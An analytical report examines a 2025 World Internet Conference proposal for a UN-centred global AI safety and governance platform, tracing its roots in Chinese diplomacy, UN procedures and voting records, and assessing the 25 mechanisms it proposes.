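# A UN-centred global framework for AI safety and governance: the proposal, its basis in Chinese diplomacy and its rivals

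## Background: the UN process on AI and China's proposals since 2023

Since 2023 the Chinese government has argued that states should make their common rules for artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the United Nations. The fullest plan for how this might work came in November 2025 from a group of experts under the World Internet Conference (WIC), an organisation based in Beijing. Their report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025, "the WIC report"), proposes a new UN platform on AI with a mandate from the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The platform would coordinate the UN bodies that already work on AI, set standards and have some authority to oversee what states do. The UN has no body with those powers today.

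The case for international rules starts from the fact that a company can train a model in one country and offer it in a hundred others, where regulators may have no authority over the company. The WIC report argues that national and regional rules therefore "struggle to impose effective constraints", while no country escapes the effects. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, appointed by the Secretary-General, had reached much the same view a year earlier in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It also warned that if each country regulates alone, countries may undercut one another on safety and rights to attract business.

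The statistics in the WIC report support this argument only weakly. The EU's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 cyber incidents between July 2023 and June 2024, but only 322 of them, about 3 per cent, hit more than one EU country, and the total includes incidents that did not involve AI. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, but it does not separate cross-border incidents from others. The reasoning about jurisdiction is sounder than the numbers and would hold even if cross-border incidents were still rare.

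A small group of countries with large AI industries could agree on common rules outside the UN, probably faster. The argument for using the UN rests on who takes part. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Of the 54 African countries in the count, 48 were party to none, while every country in the Western group was party to at least one. Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives. No others could have been, because one of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies.

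### What the UN can require of states

How much a UN platform could do depends on which part of the UN backs it. Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly may discuss almost any subject and make recommendations to states. Lawyers understand those recommendations as non-binding, according to the United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024). The Assembly's firm powers are over the UN itself. It approves the budget, divides the cost among the members and, under Article 22, can set up any subsidiary bodies it considers necessary. Most decisions need a simple majority, while budget questions and certain other important ones need two thirds. The Assembly could therefore create, staff and fund an AI platform against the wishes of a large minority, but it could not order a state to let inspectors into a laboratory.

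All UN members have agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and under Article 41 the Council can call on them to cut economic relations or communications with a country. To do so, it must first find that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It also needs nine of its fifteen votes, with none of the five permanent members voting against. The Council could in principle treat a dangerous AI project as a threat to the peace. However, the countries most likely to host such a project are China and the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, and either could veto action against it as a permanent member.

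States can also bind themselves by treaty, which creates duties only for the states that join. The UN's specialised agencies work on this basis. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, has its own founding treaty, members and powers, and an agreement links it to the UN. The Charter allows the UN to start negotiations for a new agency of this type and to recommend how existing agencies should coordinate their work, but it gives the General Assembly no general power to command them.

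The WIC report reflects these limits. It relies on the General Assembly for the platform's legitimacy and on treaties ("international conventions") for any duties of compliance, which its experts expect to build up gradually. One Assembly resolution could set up the platform within a year or so. The duties would be much harder to establish, because the governments that matter most would each have to sign and ratify the treaties. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, and a government unwilling to open its AI industry to review would be likely to invoke that phrase.

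### From the Advisory Body to the Global Digital Compact

The UN's work on AI governance sped up in October 2023, when the Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, who did not represent their governments or employers. Its terms of reference raised the possibility of a new international agency for AI and invited recommendations on the agency's possible functions, form and timing.

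In its final report of September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI declined to recommend an international AI agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Its members wrote that the case for one "has not been made thus far", and that they had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. They also doubted the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Nuclear technology depends on particular materials, states control much of it, and weapons programmes are costly and hard to hide. AI is spread across private industry, and its use in weapons may be cheap and easy to hide.

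What they asked for was lighter:

- a scientific panel that would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks;
- a policy dialogue between governments and other interested parties, twice a year;
- an exchange where standards bodies would register and compare their AI standards;
- a network of training centres for countries with little AI expertise;
- a global fund to help those countries get computing power, data and models;
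- a framework for the data on which developers train AI;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to hold the rest together.

The Advisory Body did not rule out an agency. It listed developments that could justify one, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that investigators cannot trace to any person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it said the systems of 2024 did not show. It added that the technology was moving so fast that waiting for a threat to appear could mean responding too late. An agency might set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states kept their obligations. Much of that list of functions reappears fourteen months later in the proposed UN platform. Five members of the Advisory Body are also named in the WIC report: Zeng Yi, Zhang Linghan, Wendy Hall, Anna Abramova and Jimena Viveros.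 This does not establish that they changed their minds, because the Advisory Body published a majority view that no member had to endorse in every detail, and the WIC's list of contributors includes people who only sent comments.

On 22 September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, without a vote as an annex to the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Its AI passages appear in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a web page of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Member states accepted the scientific panel and the dialogue, whose terms the General Assembly set in August 2025, but weakened or broadened the other proposals. Instead of creating a global fund, they asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of paying for capacity-building, meaning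 help with the skills and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Instead of creating a standards exchange, they called on standards bodies to work together. The AI office became a proposal for an office covering all digital technology, built on the staff of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Member states also agreed to review the whole Compact at a high-level meeting during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

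The Compact is a General Assembly text, so it is not binding. Governments considered a set of modest proposals and chose the more modest half. Any plan for a platform with oversight powers has to account for that.

### Who decides: states, or states with others

Shortly before the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and some other states proposed an amendment that bears directly on what "UN-centred" means. According to the UN economic and social department's account of the pact, the amendment would have ruled out intervention in matters of national sovereignty and put talks between governments first, at the expense of companies and civil society. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on it. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, 143 states voted for the motion, 7 voted against and 15 abstained.

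Two ideas of governance, multilateral and multi-stakeholder, were in conflict here. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations according to general principles of conduct. Multi-stakeholder governance gives companies, researchers and civil society a part alongside governments. Its supporters argue that private firms build most advanced AI and know most about it, and that governments acting alone may neglect the people AI affects. Its critics fear that the largest companies, most of them from a few rich countries, will write the rules. Natorski thinks the contrast is less sharp in practice, because AI forums admit many kinds of participant but states still decide the agenda, the wording of the text and how to carry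 it out.

China's abstention on the Congolese motion is weak evidence of its position, since the vote was on procedure and fourteen other states also abstained. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, then welcomed the Compact and said China wanted global digital governance with the UN as "the main channel".

### What China has asked for

Two official texts set out the Chinese position in more detail. One, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates from October 2023, the month the Advisory Body began work. Most of its proposals are general principles on matters such as ethics, privacy, discrimination and the misuse of AI, but a few concern the rights of states. It says that all countries should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and that foreign suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they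 sell to. China objects to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and to coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. The text names no one, but the description fits American export controls on advanced chips. On safety, the initiative calls for testing based on levels of risk and for AI that stays under human control.

The UN appears only in the last paragraph, where China supports discussions within the UN "to establish an international institution to govern AI" and to coordinate work on development and security. This is the most ambitious phrase about the UN in either text, but it is very loose. China offered only to support discussions, and specified no membership, powers or timetable for any institution that might result.

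The second text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its thirteen points concern the spread of AI, including digital infrastructure, data, use in industry, energy, public services and open-source software. Point 10, on safety, includes sharing information about risks and some form of emergency response, but does not name an organisation to run either. As part of help for developing countries, point 12 mentions platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that one country would accept another's tests. In point 11, China asks states to "take the U.N. as the main channel" for digital governance and to support the new scientific panel and dialogue.

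In the Action Plan, China thus made more specific requests about bodies that the UN had already agreed to create, and no longer called for a new UN institution to govern AI. Timing may partly explain this change. In October 2023 the UN could offer only discussion, but by July 2025 diplomats in New York were negotiating the details of the panel and the dialogue, and China could simply back them. China was still interested in new institutions, however. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same Shanghai conference. This became the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

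Both texts also include participants other than states. The Initiative welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals, and point 13 of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' plan is titled "Building an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model". Point 13 says firms should compare experience and researchers should stay in touch with officials, but it gives non-state participants no share in decisions. This fits Natorski's account of how such forums work.

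### The World Internet Conference and its experts

The World Internet Conference (WIC) began in 2014 as a yearly event in Wuzhen, in eastern China, and on 12 July 2022 became what it calls an international organisation. It is neither a UN agency nor an intergovernmental body. The WIC's *About Us* (2024) lists six founders. Five are Chinese: the companies Alibaba and Tencent, the research institute Zhejiang Lab, the national computer emergency team and the centre that runs China's internet domain names. The sixth is GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators. By 2024 about 140 organisations, companies and individuals from around 30 countries had joined.

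The WIC has no states among its members, so it cannot commit any government to anything, but it is close to the Chinese government. Huang Kunming, then head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, spoke at its inauguration, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022). In *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*, the journalist Jiaxing Li described the change of status as part of Beijing's effort to promote its own vision of cyberspace.

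Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the WIC report. The contributors include academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, as well as staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and China's state telecoms companies. However, all fourteen members of the writing group belong to Beijing research institutions or the WIC. They use terms from Chinese diplomacy, including multilateralism and a "community with a shared future", and offer the report as a reference for others.

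No Chinese ministry issued the WIC report, and its central proposal, a UN platform with oversight authority and treaty duties for its members, goes well beyond the official texts. The 2025 Action Plan contains nothing equivalent, and the closest official wording is a single phrase from 2023 about an institution to govern AI. The proposal is good evidence of what experts close to the Chinese system can advocate in public, but neither government text indicates whether Chinese negotiators would accept such oversight of China's own laboratories.

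## The shared-future idea and multilateralism as the basis of the proposal

The WIC report proposes its UN platform in a chapter titled "Practicing Multilateralism and Building a Community with a Shared Future for Humankind". Both expressions come from Chinese foreign policy. The report bases its choice of the UN mainly on these two ideas. They are also one reason to expect resistance to the plan, because about fifty states regularly vote against the shared-future phrase in UN texts.

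### From "common destiny" to "shared future"

Hu Jintao, then leader of the Chinese Communist Party, used the phrase "community of common destiny" in his report to the 2007 Party congress to describe mainland China and Taiwan. At the next congress, in 2012, he extended it to all mankind, arguing that people have only one earth to live on and countries have only one world to share.

Xi Jinping, who succeeded Hu that November, used the idea at his first meeting with foreigners as Party leader and in a speech in Moscow in March 2013. According to China Daily (2020), he presented it to the UN General Assembly in 2015 with an old saying about "a world truly shared by all". In 2018 China's legislature added the shared-future phrase to the preamble of the state constitution.

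Early official English translations used "common destiny", since the Chinese word *mingyun* means destiny or fate. Officials came to prefer "shared future" because a destiny can sound fixed in advance, though the Chinese wording stayed the same. "Destiny" suggests that countries will prosper or suffer together whether they like it or not, while "future" suggests something they can build, and Chinese officials do speak of "building" the community.

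In a 2017 speech at the UN, Xi set out the political principles of the shared-future idea that matter most to the AI proposal. He wanted the UN to be the highest authority in international affairs and states to be equal in sovereignty, which for him included non-interference in one another's affairs and an equal chance to take part in international organisations. He also called for "democratization of international relations", as opposed to domination by one country or joint rule by several. This was an argument for making common rules at the UN, and China applied it to AI six years later.

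China has since announced four global initiatives under the shared-future heading. The fullest official account of them is the State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper of 17 June 2026, in which the Chinese government presents each initiative as the answer to a problem:

| Initiative | The problem, in the government's account |
|---|---|
| Global Development Initiative | Slow progress on the UN's development goals for 2030 |
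| Global Security Initiative | Countries that seek absolute security at others' expense |
| Global Civilization Initiative | Talk of a clash of civilisations |
| Global Governance Initiative | Efforts to undermine the UN and multilateralism |

Xi announced the Global Governance Initiative in September 2025, two months before the World Internet Conference report came out. The initiative's five principles are sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and "real actions". In its closing paragraph, the report calls on the international community to follow "sovereign equality, international rule of law, and multilateralism" and to be "people-centered" and "results-oriented". The match is too close to be a coincidence. The report draws on the newest of the four initiatives at least as much as on the older shared-future slogan.

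Their title also echoes Xi. On 1 November 2025 he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI should develop with "the well-being of all humanity" in mind, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). But he proposed WAICO on that occasion rather than a UN platform.

AI takes up little of the white paper. The State Council Information Office names it, with cyberspace and outer space, as a field that lacks rules and where it wants early results. It supports a central role for the UN and says that AI governance should guard "the red line of security and ethics". On global governance in general, the government wants to repair the existing system and warns against "reinventing the wheel". The passages on AI include no proposal for a UN platform with oversight powers, so the government's main statement on the subject did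 not take up the experts' central proposal, published seven months earlier.

### The argument and how far it goes

Neither the government nor the experts set out their reasoning step by step, but their texts support this reconstruction:

1. The risks of AI cross borders, so every state has a stake in how other states control them.
2. States are sovereign equals, and each is entitled to take part in making rules that affect it.
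3. Governments trust and accept rules more readily when they had an equal part in making them.
4. The UN is the political body to which practically all states belong.
5. The common rules for AI should therefore come from the UN.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared risk to a shared role in writing the rules. Badly controlled AI could harm any country, but only a few countries have companies able to build the most advanced models. To stop a dangerous training project, the agreement of the United States and China would matter far more than that of everyone else, and negotiations among 193 governments might only cause delay. The case for universal participation is stronger for those of the platform's proposed tasks that need many governments to act, such as reporting incidents, tracing fake content or investigating crimes across borders, because these arrangements don't cover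 a country that is left out.

Equality among states does not by itself require a UN framework, because a new treaty organisation open to every state would also satisfy it. The argument for the UN also needs the white paper's claim that reforming an existing institution is better than starting another. Within the UN, the experts are consistent in choosing the General Assembly, because the vetoes in the Security Council conflict with equality.

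If one accepts the argument, it follows fairly directly that membership has to be universal and that there can be no test of political values, since states would take part as equals and not as democracies or allies. *Framing AI at the UN*, a study from the University of Lodz in Poland (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), quotes China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, on the question of values. In September 2024 he told a meeting on AI capacity-building that treating one's own values "as the sole criterion for judgment" would only create divisions.

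The remaining feature is that the proposal combines safety rules with help for development. This rests on the government's view that states, as equals, are entitled to benefit from global governance as well as take part in it. There is also a practical reason, which is that a country with no AI industry has little to gain from applying safety rules written for other countries' laboratories. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *China's vision for global AI governance* that for many developing countries, uses of AI in health care, education and farming are more immediate than debates over frontier models.

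Most of the design does not follow from the Chinese idea of a shared future, so someone could reject that idea and still want most of the mechanisms. The appendix to the WIC report lists 25 proposed mechanisms, but only two, a public education programme on AI and a system of dialogue at different levels, come under the heading of multilateralism and the shared future. The experts placed emergency response, monitoring of frontier models, compliance reviews, dispute settlement and finance under other headings, and modelled them on treaties and agencies in fields such as health, nuclear energy, trade and aviation. Even their principle of differentiated responsibility, under which poorer states would have lighter duties, comes from climate and trade law.

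The shared-future idea does not settle the hardest design question, whether countries may inspect each other's laboratories, because it includes two conflicting principles and does not rank them. The first is that one country's carelessness can harm all the others, which gives them a good case for inspecting its laboratories. The second is that states are sovereign equals who must not interfere in each other's affairs, which gives that country a good case for refusing.

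### "True multilateralism" and "small cliques"

Chinese officials often say they want "true multilateralism". In the white paper, the State Council Information Office defines the essence of multilateralism as consultation and collective decision-making "among all countries", and contrasts it with "bloc politics" and dominance by a few. This is narrower than Ruggie's definition, which as few as three states can satisfy. A G7 agreement meets Ruggie's definition but not the Chinese one, because most countries had no say in it.

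The complaint about "small circles" or "small cliques" is aimed at what this definition excludes. In a December 2024 speech to the Security Council, quoted by Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, China's UN ambassador Fu Cong objected to a few countries imposing their rules on others and to small circles "targeting specific nations". He also attacked "decoupling", the cutting of trade and supply links, and recalled Xi's warning that AI must not become "a game for rich countries and the rich".

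Fu combined two grievances that need different remedies. The first is exclusion from making rules, which a UN platform would address. The second is exclusion from technology, above all advanced chips, and giving every country a seat in a UN forum would not oblige the United States to sell them chips.

The fifth chapter of the WIC report combines the two in the same way. It opens with export controls, "technological blockades" and supply-chain decoupling, then turns to access standards and rules that "small cliques" make for themselves. The experts argue that both kinds of exclusion destroy trust, which leads governments to restrict information and makes them worse at jointly judging risks and handling crises. This is their most useful claim about cliques because it connects a trade dispute to safety. It is plausible, but they give no example of a chip restriction causing a government to withhold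 a warning.

The experts do not name any clique either. They come closest in the appendix, where they complain that joint assessments of frontier risks involve only a few countries. Yet their opening chapter describes the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a contribution to global efforts. The United States helped set up that network, which works on joint testing. The experts seem to object much more to how few countries take part in such work than to the work itself.

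The chapter presents the UN as the remedy. The experts call it the most universal, authoritative and representative body of governments, and say it can mediate between rich and poor countries. They believe that agreement on values already exists, and call it "People-Centered and AI for Good". They argue that cooperation is "the most rational choice" because nearly every government claims to protect human dignity and safety, no country can manage the risks alone, and states have already accepted texts such as the Global Digital Compact.

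That conclusion is premature, because a government can agree that everyone would be safer if all laboratories slowed down and still prefer that only the foreign ones do so. The white paper calls this problem the tragedy of the commons and responds by urging states to look beyond narrow interests. An institution needs more than an appeal, and the value of the UN platform would depend on whether its reviews and treaties changed governments' incentives.

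China also works through groups smaller than the UN. In the white paper, the government praises the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. BRICS members have also agreed to set up their own AI study group. Chinese officials could defend this by saying that these groups target nobody and impose nothing on outsiders. The distinction is fair, but G7 members could say the same about a voluntary statement on AI.

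### The phrase in UN resolutions

From 2017, Chinese diplomats worked to get the shared-future phrase into UN texts, and two Human Rights Council resolutions included it that year. Andrea Worden (2017) thought Beijing overstated this success, because the phrase appeared in one of many introductory paragraphs and the Council's resolutions are not binding.

In November 2017 the phrase entered security resolutions in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Diplomat's *A Community of Shared Future* (2017) described this as a big victory in Beijing's eyes that the foreign press hardly noticed. The resolutions concerned weapons in space, and one was *Further Practical Measures for the Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space*. The phrase has also appeared since 2017 in *No First Placement of Weapons in Outer Space*, according to China Daily.

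Opposition then grew. The table draws on UN meeting records, including *First Committee Submits Six Drafts to General Assembly*, and on *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a tally by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

| Year | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Further Practical Measures*, whole text, committee | 121 | 5 | 45 | United Nations |
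| 2019 | *No First Placement*, paragraph with the phrase, committee | 114 | 42 | 10 | United Nations |
| 2024 | *Further Practical Measures*, whole text, committee | 122 | 50 | 8 | Reaching Critical Will |
| 2025 | *No First Placement*, paragraph with the phrase, Assembly | 110 | 51 | 8 | Reaching Critical Will |
| 2025 | *No First Placement*, whole text, Assembly | 123 | 52 | 5 | Reaching Critical Will |

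The five opponents in 2017 were France, Israel, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ten states that abstained in the 2019 vote on the paragraph included Canada, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and Turkey. In 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom, France and India asked for the separate votes on *No First Placement*.

These figures are a poor measure of how states view the phrase itself. The United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* records that Russia submitted both space drafts in 2024. Many states dislike the Russian and Chinese approach to space weapons whatever the wording. In 2025 almost as many states opposed the paragraph as opposed the whole resolution. The phrase did lose some support. Thirteen fewer states voted for the paragraph than for the full text, mostly because fewer states voted on it at all.

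A dispute in 2020 was more clearly about the wording, because it did not involve weapons. The draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary contained the words "our shared vision for a common future". Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States objected. The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* reports that they found the language too close to the Chinese government's ideology. NDTV's *UN Changes Phrase In 75th Anniversary Draft After India, 5 Others Object* (2020) notes that the wording only resembled the Chinese phrase. The president of the General Assembly, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande, replaced it with "the common future of present and coming generations". China, backed by Pakistan, Russia and Syria, sent the UN a letter, according to Zee News. India and China were in a border crisis at the time, but Indian officials told The Wire that India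 had consistently opposed such wording in other forums.

China answers that no country owns the phrase. After another round of separate votes in 2022, when China Daily counted the phrase in three First Committee resolutions, a Chinese ambassador called it a neutral term "without any ideological undertone". Beijing Review also quotes him as saying that expressions in UN documents "are not the proprietary rights of any country". The phrase is harmless, but the objectors argue that Chinese officials later cite each appearance as international approval of Xi's foreign policy, which makes a vote for the phrase look like a vote for the policy.

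In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, so a Chinese text on AI can win consensus when it offers practical help. This record suggests that a resolution on the UN platform could leave out the shared-future slogan without changing the design.

### How Chinese diplomats talk about AI

The Lodz study provides the most systematic evidence on how China presents AI at the UN. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło used the website of China's UN mission to collect the Chinese-language texts of 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They marked passages by theme and counted how often two themes occurred in the same passage.

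AI was a minor subject, with 322 of 8,451 marked segments, or just under 4 per cent. Development was by far the largest, with about a third. When the diplomats discussed AI, they connected it most often with development, which accounted for 165 of the 412 overlaps between AI and another theme, or 40 per cent. Governance came next with 121, well ahead of security with 54, society with 36 and the economy with 29. Only 7 overlaps were with the theme of hegemony and the West.

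The two researchers also found that the speeches said little about how anyone would enforce rules, and nothing about China's own use of AI for surveillance. They conclude that the central feature of this language is a deliberate "normative ambiguity", in which terms such as fairness and inclusiveness attract a broad coalition, especially of developing countries, without committing China to any particular legal standard.

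The counts are good evidence of what Chinese diplomats emphasise but weaker evidence of what they intend, because the study does not compare China with other countries, and diplomats of many countries speak vaguely at the UN. The study also gives two figures for its smallest category, hegemony and the West, with 196 segments in the text and 232 in the table, but the difference hardly affects the results for AI. The low overlap between AI and hegemony suggests that attacks on small circles, though prominent in the speeches the study quotes, are a small part of what Chinese diplomats usually say about AI.

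### Criticisms and replies

The charge of vagueness applies to the shared-future idea as a whole. The scholar Chuchu Zhang treats its breadth as useful, since other countries can interpret the idea by their own priorities, such as economic growth, infrastructure or regional security. That is a reasonable defence of a diplomatic slogan but a poor one of a basis for rules, because governments that read a principle differently will disagree as soon as they start drafting. Xiao replies instead that principles came first and practice is following, with China's 2023 initiative on AI supplying the norms and the 2025 Action Plan moving on to practical cooperation. But few governments would oppose most of that cooperation, and the WIC experts took their more demanding mechanisms from other treaties, so the critics are right on the narrow point that the idea cannot guide design by itself.

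David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, makes the more serious charge that the concept is "premised on the supremacy of national sovereignty" over human rights. There is some evidence for this in the official texts. The State Council Information Office calls sovereign equality the "supreme norm" of relations between states, and when it refers to democracy in global governance, it usually means equality among governments. In a September 2024 position paper quoted by Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, China called for AI governance based on "full respect for national policies and practices". Read literally, that would shield a government's surveillance of its own citizens from outside criticism.

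The government replies that people are the "direct beneficiaries" of global governance, that security and development protect their rights, and that China has joined 29 international human rights instruments. Xiao considers it understandable that countries regulate AI according to their own political systems and legal traditions, and wants those systems to work together better. This may be enough for technical standards, but it does not help a person whose complaint is against the national system. The World Internet Conference experts go somewhat further than the official texts. They give civil society a duty of outside supervision and propose binding dispute procedures open to governments, companies and the public, but they do not say whether citizens could bring a case against their own government.

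Critics also say the idea serves Chinese power. The historian Steve Tsang sees in it a China-centred order placed above the liberal one, and the journalist Bill Hayton calls it an attack on the post-1945 system of international organisations and alliances. The Chinese scholars Xu Jin and Guo Chu accept part of the premise. They trace the concept to China's growing economic interests abroad and say it took on political and security meanings later. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, takes a middle position, arguing that China wants to shape how others think about sovereignty and authority but is trying to rebalance the UN rather than replace it. It says China's call for more representation responds to "genuine grievances" in developing countries. It doubts China's means more than its motives, because the white paper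 contains no major new funding.

The shared-future idea can serve China's interests and still be right about which countries deserve a seat, so a better test is what the proposed design would give China. Formally, China would have one vote in 193, but influence in the UN also comes from money, staff and the drafting of texts. According to the State Council Information Office, China's share of the UN's regular budget rose from under 1 per cent in 2000 to over 20 per cent in 2025, second only to the United States' share, and the share of Chinese employees in UN agencies is growing. The United States could match that influence inside a UN platform. If it stayed outside, China would be the platform's largest funder and its only leading AI power.

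## How the proposed UN platform would be built

Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the World Internet Conference (WIC) report on 8 November 2025 at the WIC's annual summit in Wuzhen, according to China Daily (2025). Zeng heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a Cambridge research programme on AI's future. Their project belongs to an AI committee that the WIC set up in 2024. The committee's chief chair is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud (China Daily, 2025). According to an October 2023 members' list (China Daily, 2023), the WIC's chair was the minister in charge of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI services in China.

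Besides the two leaders and the writing group, the report credits 61 experts and contributors, about ten of whom work outside China. Staff of the Chinese AI developer MiniMax and the online branches of state media also took part. The list includes no American AI developer, so the companies that make many of the leading models had no part in designing a platform that would oversee them.

### From four problems to 25 mechanisms

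The experts start from four problems:

- Nobody can predict AI's breakthroughs well enough to prepare for the risks, and international rules take years to negotiate while developers release new models within months.
- Countries differ in wealth, skills and priorities, so they want different things from common rules.
- Governments, companies, researchers and the public all have some part in governing AI, but nobody has settled who answers for what.
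- Geopolitical rivalry makes governments less able to deal with the other three problems together.

Each problem has its own chapter. Of the 25 mechanisms in the appendix, ten are about risks, nine about inequality between countries, four about responsibilities and two about rivalry. The table groups them by the kind of work they would involve, though a few could go in more than one group.

| Work | Number | Examples | Main models |
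|---|---|---|---|
| Science and dialogue | 5 | Tracking the technology, public education, talks at different levels | Climate panel, weapons conventions |
| Safety | 10 | Monitoring frontier models, shared tests, tracing fake content, emergency response | Nuclear, health and aviation agencies |
| Access | 5 | Technology transfer, finance, training, lighter duties for poorer states | World Trade Organization, health agency, climate convention |
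| Compliance | 5 | Reviews of states' conduct, hearings on decisions, dispute settlement | World Trade Organization, nuclear agency, UN human rights reviews |

The World Trade Organization is a model for 11 of the 25 mechanisms, more than any other body. It is not part of the UN and has its own founding treaty.

The UN platform appears in a single paragraph near the end of the WIC report, where the experts suggest that the international community "could further explore" creating it. It has no row in the appendix, and the experts do not explain which of the 25 mechanisms it would run. Other bodies would handle some of them. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI would lead public education, existing standards organisations would work on tracing AI-generated content, and the World Bank and regional development banks would help raise money. But the experts name no body with the authority to suspend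 dangerous research or freeze financial flows in an emergency. The platform is the obvious candidate for these powers, which would be the most demanding it had.

### Putting the existing UN bodies on one agenda

Construction would begin with bodies that the UN already has. The experts list four:

- UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, works on the ethics of AI.
- ITU works on technical standards and infrastructure.
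- The Human Rights Council deals with privacy and digital rights.
- The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy leads work on the Global Digital Compact.

A coordination mechanism would give all four a common agenda covering values, standards, risks and capacity-building, with the Compact at its centre. The platform would come later and build on the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has replaced the envoy's office.

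A common agenda is a sensible first step. Facial recognition, for example, raises questions of accuracy, ethics and privacy, and three UN bodies working separately could easily publish advice that a national regulator cannot reconcile. A common agenda would also help small countries, which cannot send specialists to every meeting.

The General Assembly could set up only part of this arrangement by itself. The Human Rights Council is one of its subsidiary bodies and the digital office belongs to the UN Secretariat, so the Assembly can give both tasks. UNESCO and ITU are specialised agencies, so the Assembly can only recommend that they cooperate. Their membership can also differ from the UN's. The United States, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

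ITU and UNESCO have also led a joint working group of UN agencies on AI since 2021. The experts do not discuss how their mechanism would improve on it. One plausible difference is that member states, rather than agency staff, would set the agenda. The mechanism is still the easiest part of the plan to carry out, since it needs no treaty and threatens no government. By itself, it would do little about the most dangerous AI systems, because none of the four bodies tests frontier models.

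### From an Assembly mandate to oversight

Under its General Assembly mandate, the platform would coordinate, hold discussions and set standards, and it would have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". The treaties would come later, so the platform would gain authority to oversee states before they had accepted any duties.

With only an Assembly mandate, the platform could publish voluntary standards for governments and companies. It could also help governments that asked, request reports from all governments, compare those reports with other evidence and publish its findings. Anything stronger, such as entering a laboratory, demanding a company's test results or ordering a pause in training, would need a treaty or the consent of the state concerned.

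The experts' own footnotes support this reading. For eight of the platform's tasks, they cite an existing instrument as a precedent:

| Task | Precedent | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Chicago Convention on civil aviation | Treaty |
| Risk governance | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Treaty |
| Ethical review | Framework Convention on Tobacco Control | Treaty |
| Capacity-building | General Assembly resolution on AI, 2024 | Non-binding resolution |
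| Duties to comply | Framework Convention on Climate Change | Treaty |
| Sharing information on risks | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Treaty |
| Emergency response | International Health Regulations | Binding rules under the World Health Organization's constitution |
| Recognition of standards | Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea | Treaty |

Capacity-building is the only task whose precedent is an Assembly resolution. The tobacco treaty is a strange model for ethical review because it aims to reduce tobacco supply and consumption. The other precedents fit their tasks well enough, and they suggest that states usually accept international standards, notification duties and emergency rules through legally binding agreements.

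The appendix includes one counterexample, the Universal Periodic Review, which the General Assembly created in 2006. Every UN member answers questions from other governments about its human rights record every four to five years. No treaty requires this, and nearly all states have taken part. The Assembly could create a similar review for AI, in which governments would explain their laws, testing arrangements and handling of serious incidents. However, a government can reject the recommendations it receives, and the United States did not attend its scheduled review in November 2025. Reviewers would also depend largely on what a government chose to tell them about its companies.

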